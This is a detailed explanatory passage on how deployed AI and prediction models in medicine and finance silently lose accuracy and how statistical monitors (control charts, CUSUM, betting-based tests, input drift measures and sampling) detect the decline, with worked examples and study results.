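Gradual change is easier to miss than sudden change. In England, the calibration of a model that predicted heart disease slowly worsened as more people took cholesterol-lowering statins, which reduced the risk for people with the same risk factors. Chance variation can hide a decline like this. If a program reads 1,000 X-rays a month and its error rate rises from 5% to 7% over a year, the average increase is about 0.17 percentage points a month, while chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 0.7. Statistical alarms are designed to detect such trends.

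Many sudden changes can also add up to a gradual one. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same program and each replaces its scanner in a different month, which raises the program's error rate there from 5% to 10%. The manufacturer would see the average error rate across all 20 climb by a quarter of a percentage point a month for 20 months, even though each hospital's rate jumped only once.

Recurring change comes and goes, usually with the seasons. Flu is much more common in winter, so a program may give too many or too few warnings every January and recover by summer. If engineers adjust it in January without allowing for the season, it may be wrong in July. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States, had more than one of these problems. It relied too heavily on simple seasonal patterns and grew steadily worse until it greatly overestimated how much flu there was.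 It also missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

### New equipment and new record codes

A program can also fail when the patients are the same but the hospital measures or records them differently. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a program that looked for hip fractures on X-rays and had learned to rely on clues about which scanner took the image and when the doctor ordered it. When researchers compared patients who matched on these details, the program's performance dropped significantly. A new scanner could therefore make the program perform worse even if it took better pictures.

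Another model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It deteriorated suddenly when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. In this case, researchers could fix the problem by changing how they fed the data into the model.

Changes in diagnosis codes cause similar trouble. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the apparent frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20%. Payment rules can also affect which codes hospitals use. After sepsis got new codes and payment rules, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Patients can't have changed that quickly, so hospitals were probably giving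 the diagnosis to milder cases. A program trained on the old records would then seem to miss many cases of sepsis.

Changes in routine can make a model less accurate even when every measurement is correct. In one study, the timing of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests, presumably because doctors order unusual tests when they are worried. If a hospital makes such a test routine for all new patients, the order no longer indicates worry, and the model may rate healthy patients as high-risk.

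### Updates and serving faults

Many AI systems can change after they are put into use. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may get a new version without knowing it, so test results from January may not apply to the version in use in June. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean it got worse, because a different answer can be just as good or better, and language models can vary their answers even without an update.

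An update can make a model less accurate on some cases while improving its average accuracy. A model that learns from new cases may lose some of what it learned from old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 6% to 5% for 98% of patients but raises it from 10% to 50% for the 2% with a rare disease. The overall error rate still falls from 6.1% to 5.9%, so the supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement.

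A model can also get worse because of a serving fault, a problem in the computers and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's programming tool sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

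The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to see in an average error rate. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of requests wrong, and a fault ruins every answer it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the error rate rises only to 5.8%, but at 16% it would reach about 20%. The real faults did not ruin every answer they affected, so they were even harder to spot. Anthropic admits that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began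 complaining in early August, but the company didn't start the investigation that found the faults until late that month, and it finished the last repairs in mid-September.

Ordinary software monitoring would not necessarily have helped, since it mainly checks whether a system is running and how fast it responds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures, in which a system keeps returning technically valid answers while their quality falls. The cause may be the incoming data, the model, the servers or the way people use the answers, so a hospital that monitors only the model could easily miss a fault elsewhere. None of the 94 sources the paper reviews covers monitoring for a whole system.

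### When a system changes its own data

A program's decisions can affect the records that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose a sepsis program flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 30 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 30 of the flagged patients, so the program seems to have become less accurate and raised 70 false alarms, when it actually raised 40.

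Retraining on these records could turn the apparent decline into a real one. The new version would learn that such patients are fairly safe and might stop flagging them. Doctors would then treat them later, and more of them would develop sepsis. To avoid this feedback loop, the developer needs to know which patients received treatment because of an alert, and ideally what happened to similar patients who did not.

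### When the people checking get worse

Hospitals often rely on staff to catch a program's mistakes, but using the program may make staff less able to do so. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out such growths in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date. Before the centres introduced the AI, the 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, that rate was 22.4% on days without the AI. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large (p = 0.009).

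Something probably changed, but it may not have been the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired, and doubts that such experienced people would lose a skill in three months. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

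On days with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. The drop could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

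| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced group's rate was higher than at the start, but the difference almost vanished after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found no decline over three years in the detection rate for examinations without AI. However, doctors may improve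 with practice over that time, which could hide a loss.

The studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

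A hospital can switch off a failing program, as Michigan did, and expect its staff to cope if they have only become less attentive. But if they have lost the skill, switching it off leaves patients relying on staff who are less able to do the task themselves. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off and measuring staff performance separately with and without it. They also note that doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may spend more on other parts of the examination, so a lower score on one task need not mean worse care overall.

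### How human decline compares

Fatigue has no equivalent in a locked program. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* lists fatigue and inattention as key reasons doctors miss growths. Fatigue can develop within a shift but usually goes away with rest.

Ageing is much slower, and its effect is hard to separate from that of experience. In the Polish study, each additional year since medical school was associated with about 2% lower odds of finding an adenoma, a difference that could be due to chance. In Norway, the experienced doctors were on average about ten years older than their less experienced colleagues and found fewer polyps, even before AI was introduced. But the two groups saw different patients, and the less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of some polyps.

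Losing a skill through lack of practice is the closest human parallel to drift, because the person may not notice the loss until they need the skill. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to letters about their study, point to airline pilots, whose manual flying skills have suffered from heavy use of automation. Practice can restore such skills. Going back to an older version of a program can undo a bad update, but it won't help if the patients or the equipment have changed.

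People have to adapt to new circumstances too. The more sensitive troponin tests also made results harder for doctors to interpret. But a doctor can read about the new test or ask a colleague why so many results are positive, while a locked program will keep treating the results as it did before.

A decline in people's performance can make a machine look better. If the Polish centres had judged their AI only by comparing days with and without it, they would have credited it with finding adenomas in an extra 2.9% of patients. They would not have seen that both detection rates were lower than the same doctors' rate before the AI was introduced.

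## Detecting degradation when outcomes are known

Researchers found the drop in detection rates at the Polish centres only because they had figures from before the AI was introduced. A hospital that compares a program's error rate only with the previous month's has no such baseline and can miss a slow decline, because the rate changes little from month to month.

Suppose a hospital learns the correct answer for 1,000 cases a month, and the program's error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 8% over a year. From one month to the next, chance changes the measured error rate far more than this climb does. If the hospital investigates only month-to-month rises so large that chance alone would produce them 5% of the time, it will investigate in about 8% of the months when the program is getting worse. If the program stays the same, twelve such comparisons a year will still cause at least one false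 alarm in nearly half of all years.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored whether the scores of a language model that grades other models' answers were moving away from human graders' scores. An ordinary test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for continuous use raised one in about 3%.

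One improvement is to compare every month with a fixed baseline. Guan and colleagues describe a rule that raises an alarm when accuracy falls a set amount below its level in the original validation. The hospital has to choose that amount.

### Control charts

In 1924, Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the Bell telephone company, proposed plotting a measure of manufacturing quality over time, with a line at its normal level and limits on either side. Engineers usually put the limits three standard deviations from the line and investigate any point outside them.

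For a program with a 5% error rate and 1,000 cases a month, the chart's upper limit is about 7.1%. If the rate jumps to 8%, the chart will probably show it within a month or two. If it rises only to 6%, the first alarm takes about a year on average.

The chart works much less well with few cases. At 100 a month, the limit rises to 11.5%, so only a month with 12 or more errors sets off an alarm. A program whose error rate has risen to 8% takes about ten months on average to set one off. Before then, the hospital might see several months with eight to ten errors each. Together, these months are good evidence of a decline, but none crosses the limit. Many users add rules to catch these patterns, such as investigating seven points in a row above the center line, although every extra rule adds false alarms.

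### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from many cases. Its user first chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀, and a worse rate that needs detecting, p₁. Each new case then changes a running score, S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Lₜ)

Here L is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the worse rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one. It is ln(p₁/p₀) for an error and ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₀)) for a correct answer. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

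A score set up to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% goes up by ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 with each error and down by 0.032 with each correct case, but never below zero. Starting from zero, one error takes the score to 0.470, five correct cases bring it down to 0.310, and a second error takes it to 0.780. Without the floor at zero, a year of good performance would push the score far below zero, and a later decline in performance would have to bring it all the way back up before it could set off an alarm.

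A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the number of cases between the start of a decline and the alarm. With h = ln(10,000) = 9.21, false alarms come on average no more often than once per 10,000 cases. To estimate the delay, divide h by the average amount that each case adds once the error rate is 8%:

Average per case = 0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0081

Delay ≈ 9.21 / 0.0081 ≈ 1,140 cases

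That is about a month at 1,000 cases with known outcomes a month, and almost a year at 100. Either way, the program makes about 34 more errors before the alarm than it would have made at 5%. The delay depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Cases until the alarm | At 1,000 cases a month | At 100 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9,280 | 9 months | Nearly 8 years |
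| 8% | 1,140 | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| 10% | 450 | 2 weeks | 4–5 months |
| 15% | 130 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

Each row assumes a CUSUM designed for that row's rise. The formula, from the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the largest term. A closer approximation for the rise to 8% gives about 1,040 cases.

The false-alarm limit is much further from the true rate. The limit is one per 10,000 cases, but the true average in this example is less than one per million. A hospital willing to accept one false alarm per 10,000 cases could lower h to about 4.2 and detect the rise in about 410 cases, or four months at 100 a month. Simulating the monitor before choosing a threshold is therefore worthwhile. A CUSUM set to give false alarms as rarely as the monthly chart with 100 cases would detect the rise to 8% in about five months,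 half the time the chart needs.

In 1971, the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method with the same limit on false alarms can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM (surveyed in *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). But the proof assumes that cases are independent, the error rate changes abruptly and the user knows the rates before and after the change.

Hospitals seldom know the normal error rate exactly. The Copenhagen program got 13 of 99 knees wrong, so its true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 21%. A CUSUM with 13% as its normal rate would raise repeated false alarms if the true rate were 20%, and could miss a serious decline in accuracy if it were 8%.

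The choice of second rate also matters. In the example, one error outweighs between 14 and 15 correct answers, so the score tends to climb only when the error rate is above about 6.4%. A program whose error rate settled at 6% could run for years without an alarm. If the rate rose steadily from 5% to 8% over a year, with 1,000 cases a month, the alarm would probably come in the eighth or ninth month, when the rate was already about 7%.

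### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ, which the user chooses. This limit holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks at the results.

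The test compares an upper bound on the program's original error rate, based on testing before use, with a lower bound on its average error rate since monitoring began. The software recalculates the lower bound as outcomes arrive. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. If the upper bound is 6% and the tolerance is two points, the hospital gets an alarm once it can be confident that the average rate since monitoring began is above 8%.

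The test doesn't require a guess about the new error rate or the kind of drift. It assumes that cases are independent and that the severity assigned to any single error has an upper limit. It also requires true outcomes for at least some cases. The outcomes can arrive late, but those cases must be typical of the rest.

Because the test measures errors, it doesn't respond to drift that does no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a program that reads handwritten digits, setting the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by ten points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and moved the digits in a third set. Only the images with moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although a person would probably find them the easiest to read.

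The test's main weakness is that it uses the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a program makes errors in 5% of its first 10,000 cases and 10% of the cases after that. The average does not pass 7% for another 6,667 cases, even before any allowance for chance. Starting a new test at every case solves this problem, since one of the tests will begin close to the decline. The hospital then no longer has a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but by another of Lorden's results, the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. CUSUM provides the same kind of guarantee.

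Newer tests often treat monitoring as a series of bets. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025), an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the program's error rate is above a tolerated level, ε. After t cases, the gambler's wealth is:

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

For each case, the gambler must choose the bet size λ before learning the outcome z, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If the error rate stays at or below ε, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

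This is closely related to CUSUM. If ε is 5% and every bet is 0.632, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.968. Their logarithms are 0.470 and −0.032, the same steps as before. But a gambler who always bets the same amount loses nearly everything during a long period of good performance, so better strategies bet less while the program is doing well. Timans and colleagues' method needs outcomes to arrive after each decision, but it assumes nothing about how the data drift.

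Li's experiments suggest that betting tests can work well in practice. When the grading model changed to a slightly more lenient version, a betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A classical detector also based on Page's work detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, although Li had calibrated the detector carefully.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true outcomes needed by using a second model to predict the rest. Suppose the program is wrong in 6% of cases when judged against these predictions. In a small sample with known true outcomes, the predictions give an error rate of 5%, but the real rate is 7%. The 6% estimate is therefore raised by two points, to 8%. Zhang and colleagues prove the same kind of false-alarm guarantee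 as Podkopaev and Ramdas. It holds however poor the predictions are, although poor predictions save little time.

Many popular drift detectors have no such guarantee. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that one of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within a single window of data but not over a whole stream, where the number of windows keeps growing.

A guarantee also can't be relied on if its assumptions are false. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a related test on forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. The test assumes that the order of the scores carries no information, which is rarely true of measurements taken over time. It raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed false alarms in only about seven. Some of these alarms could have reflected real changes in the data, but the whole system also raised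 alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift.

The alarms also did harm, because each one automatically changed how the forecasts were corrected. During one disturbance in the weather data, these changes made the error about 12 times as large as without the monitor. Hospital cases can also be related to one another, for example when one badly adjusted scanner spoils a whole morning's images. Han and Qu recommend running a monitor on past data from a stable period, which would show whether it raises too many alarms before anyone has to act on them.

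### Declines that the average hides

All these methods can miss a decline that affects only some patients. Suppose a tenth of patients have their X-rays taken on one old scanner, and a program's error rate for those patients rises from 5% to 15%. The overall rate rises only to 6%. Based on the figures in the table, a CUSUM designed to detect that overall rise would need about 9,280 cases. A CUSUM that tracked only the old scanner would need about 130 cases from that scanner, or about 1,300 cases overall.

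The overall error rate can even fall, as it did in the earlier example when an update raised the error rate from 10% to 50% for the 2% of patients with a rare disease. A separate CUSUM for those patients would detect the problem after about 18 of them, or roughly 900 patients in all.

Li found the same pattern in language-model data with an artificial decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline, even when it checked 30% of the answers against the stronger grader. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of checking.

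Separate monitors can add false alarms, particularly if each patient belongs to several groups, such as an age band, a sex and a scanner. If every case counts towards ten overlapping groups, raising h from 9.21 to 11.51 roughly restores the original limit on false alarms but makes the delay about 25% longer, which is usually acceptable. Choosing the right groups in advance is a harder problem, and a very small group may take years to supply enough cases.

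### When treatment changes the outcome

As in the earlier sepsis example, treatment that works can make correct warnings look like false alarms. Monitoring only the patients who did not get extra treatment avoids this problem, but it can hide degradation. As doctors come to trust the program, they treat more of the patients it rates as high-risk, so the untreated patients are increasingly the easy cases. The error rate among them can then fall while the program stays the same or even gets worse.

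Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose checking calibration instead. The hospital checks whether about 20% of the untreated patients to whom the program gave a 20% risk became ill, and does the same at other risk levels. The result no longer depends on how many high-risk patients the doctors treated, as long as one of two conditions holds.

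The first condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. This fails if doctors notice warning signs that the program does not use, although the hospital can adjust for any signs it records. The second condition allows hidden signs as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose doctors always treat the sickest patients among those with a predicted risk of 20%, so that only 15% of the untreated ones become ill. If that figure later rises to 20%, the five-point change is real, even though neither figure is right for the group as a whole.

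Too much trust in a program can still delay an alarm. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the program got worse mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because hardly any of them went untreated. When it got worse for low-risk and high-risk patients alike, the doctors' trust made little difference. Where it is ethical, a hospital could withhold the program's advice for a few randomly chosen patients to see how they fare without it.

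### A trial run on surgical patients

Feng and colleagues also tried their method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a program on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then left it unchanged. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and used a form of CUSUM to monitor the program's performance on the rest. This CUSUM estimated normal performance from the first 200 patients and kept updating that estimate, which avoids treating an uncertain baseline as exact.

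Monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The score started to climb in May 2020, but the alarm did not come until late 2020, so the detection delay was probably about half a year. Feng and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the anaesthetists changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 affected many patients' health. The chart could not be used to distinguish between these causes, so a hospital would have needed staff to investigate.

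The alarm is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. A second statistical method also raised an alarm in late 2020, but it used the same patients. The researchers also had to assume that their first condition held. Monitoring would have been harder if doctors had been acting on the program's predictions, but this was a simulation on old records.

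A version of the program that the researchers retrained after every ten patients set off no alarm, but the comparison isn't a fair test of retraining. Retraining used 40% of the data, so it took longer to collect the 200 patients needed for a baseline, and monitoring of this version began only in October 2020. By then the apparent change was five months old, and some of the baseline patients had had their operations during the pandemic.

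## Detecting degradation when outcomes are unknown or late

Nausea after surgery appears within hours or days, so the San Francisco hospital could soon check its program's predictions. Banks wait much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of 30–180 days to confirm a fraud and 12–36 months to learn whether a borrower will default. If outcomes arrive 90 days late, a CUSUM that needs five weeks of cases to detect a rise in the error rate will raise its alarm about four months after the rise began.

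Some outcomes are never known. A bank can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. A hospital may never learn that a program missed a fracture if nobody rereads the X-ray and the patient goes elsewhere. Without outcomes to check, engineers have to examine the program's inputs and outputs for signs that its performance is declining.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

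The simplest approach is to measure how far the inputs have moved from those on which the program was tested. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In an earlier example, the share of patients over 60 fell from 80% to 50%, which gives a PSI of 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 counts as drift. The error rate in that example rose from 8% to 12.5%, so an alarm would have been right. But if the program had been equally accurate with older and younger patients, the PSI would still have been 0.42 and the error rate would not have changed.

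Other methods can also flag changes that don't matter. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of patients below each age in two periods. With 100,000 cases in each period, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. For images, engineers can train a second program to distinguish old X-rays from new ones. Guan and colleagues explain that an AUROC near 0.5 means the program can't distinguish them, while a high score means something has changed. The change might be a new scanner whose images the original program still reads accurately.

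### Estimating accuracy from the program's confidence

If a program gives a probability with each answer, we can estimate its error rate more directly, without checking any answers. If the program is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose it reads 1,000 X-rays, 600 with 98% confidence and 400 with 90%. It should get 948 right, an error rate of 5.2%. If harder cases arrive and the split changes to 300 and 700, the estimated error rate rises to 7.6%.

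*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a variant that uses a confidence cut-off. If the program was right on 95% of the original cases, engineers set the cut-off at the confidence level that 95% of those cases exceeded. If only 90% of new cases exceed it, they estimate the program's accuracy on those cases at 90%.

Both estimates assume that a given confidence level still corresponds to the same accuracy as before. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that average confidence equals accuracy for a calibrated score, but points out that calibration is only an assumption until someone refits the score to new outcomes. Models calibrated on their original data frequently lose calibration when the inputs change, according to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026). Some models are badly calibrated from the start. In the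 earlier test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, so its estimated error rate would be about 2% instead of 18%.

### Measuring disagreement among models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on cases like those in the data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the data don't determine the answer. Growing disagreement among them can therefore be a sign that a model is giving answers that its training data don't support.

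Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a method called D3M. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** Engineers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The program's own answer comes from averaging over the range. Each random draw from the range gives an alternative set of answers, standing in for another model that fits the data.
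2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of original cases that it did not use for training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. It calculates how often each set differs from the program's own answers and records the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn how high the rate normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate would have been among the top 10% of the recorded ones.

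None of this requires outcomes for the new cases, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private records. But a hospital that tested one batch a week would get about five false alarms in a year when nothing changed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three tasks where they knew a program's performance had dropped. The tasks were predicting heart disease in patients from new hospitals, classifying newly collected photographs, and detecting cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital.

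| New cases per batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The figures are the share of batches that set off an alarm. They are probably optimistic because the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these particular declines, and a hospital can't tune a monitor to a decline that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also left out training runs whose false-alarm rate on original data was above 10%, which is fair because a hospital could make the same check before using the monitor. With 50 cases, an older method called Detectron did better on heart disease (82%) and photographs (83%), but it needs the training data and has to train further models during monitoring.

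The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a program that predicted death within 14 days. When the researchers trained the program on older records and ran it on patients from 2018 to 2021, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it only on patients aged 18–52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell sharply, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. This difference in response is useful because methods that only compare inputs often raise alarms in both situations. However, few hospitals would use a program trained on young adults for people over 85 without expecting it to perform worse.

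D3M also has mathematical guarantees, but only for an idealised version that searches every model that fits the original data well. With enough training data, this version's false-alarm rate is barely above the chosen level when the change is harmless. When the change is harmful, it is very likely to raise an alarm given enough new cases, as long as the models can disagree with the program more on the new cases than on the old ones. If they can't, an alarm is hardly more likely than it would be for a harmless change, however many new cases there are. This failure is less likely when the original program is more accurate.

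The guarantees also assume that the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

### The decline that leaves no trace

Suppose a bank's program predicts that applicants with high debts will default and that everyone else will repay. Then the economy weakens and more people with low debts default:

| | High debts (predicted to default) | Of these, default | Low debts (predicted to repay) | Of these, default | Error rate |
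|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 900 | 30 | 5% |
| After | 100 | 80 | 900 | 120 | 14% |

The error rate has almost tripled, but the applicants and the predictions are the same as before. Only the number of defaults among people with low debts has changed, and the bank won't have that figure for a year or more.

No statistic calculated from a locked program's inputs and outputs can reveal a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. The program's outputs depend only on its inputs, so the statistic does too, and it behaves exactly as it did before the change. This applies to confidence and disagreement as well as PSI. Solozobov suggests that disagreement among several models might reveal such a change, but it can't if the models are fixed. It could if the bank retrained one of them on recent outcomes, but the monitor would then depend on outcomes.

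Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapt control charts to detect concept drift when outcomes are not available. Any such method can detect drift only when it also affects the inputs or outputs, as it often does. The pandemic, for example, changed both what a fever meant and who was in hospital. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a program is still accurate.

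### A test on 1.37 million loans

Solozobov trained a simple model on loans that the American lender Lending Club made in 2008, then monitored it on loans from each year to 2018. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the model's risk scores, its uncertainty and its confidence, and a combined score counted how many had passed their limits, giving some more weight than others. Solozobov then damaged the data in three ways: by adding random noise to details such as income, by adding the same noise and also reversing some outcomes, or by reversing outcomes alone. The figures for 2013 are typical:

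| Change to the 2013 loans | PSI of inputs | PSI of risk scores | Combined score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.890 | 1.029 | 1 |
| Noise in inputs | 1.944 | 1.211 | 1 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.944 | 1.211 | 1 |
| 25% of outcomes reversed | 1.890 | 1.029 | 1 |

In every year, the monitors responded to the noise but did not respond at all to the reversed outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a companion study of online payment fraud, found the same pattern. Solozobov acknowledges that the zero response demonstrates the mathematical limit and is not a discovery, because the monitors never used the outcomes.

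Even the noise would have been hard for a real lender to notice. The combined score had been at its maximum since 2012 even on undamaged data, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. In 2013, the noise raised the PSI of the inputs by 0.05, while ordinary changes moved it by 0.40 between 2013 and 2014. The noise had a much larger effect in some other years, up to 1.84, but Solozobov measured it by comparing damaged and undamaged copies of the same loans, and a lender has only one copy. Retraining the model or updating the comparison year would help, but might make a slow decline look normal.

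### Checking a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to find out the correct answer for some cases. A hospital can choose X-rays at random and ask specialists to read them, preferably before they learn the program's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. The number of cases needed depends on the error rate, p, and the acceptable margin, e:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.000225, or about 811 cases.

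| Margin | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 203 |
| 1.5 points | 811 |
| 1 point | 1,825 |
| 0.5 points | 7,299 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many cases. The total number of X-rays hardly matters if it is large, so a company serving 500 hospitals needs about the same sample as one serving five. It would need separate samples, though, to detect a decline at a single hospital. Staff can also run a CUSUM on the checked cases, but how quickly it detects a decline then depends on how many cases they check. With the settings used earlier, a hospital that reads 1,000 X-rays a month and checks a tenth of them would take about 11 months to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

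Checking works only when someone can find out the answer now. A fraud team can phone a customer about a suspicious payment, but nobody can look up whether a new loan will default in two years. A bank could approve a few applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay, although it would lose money on some of them.

### Checking doubtful cases more often

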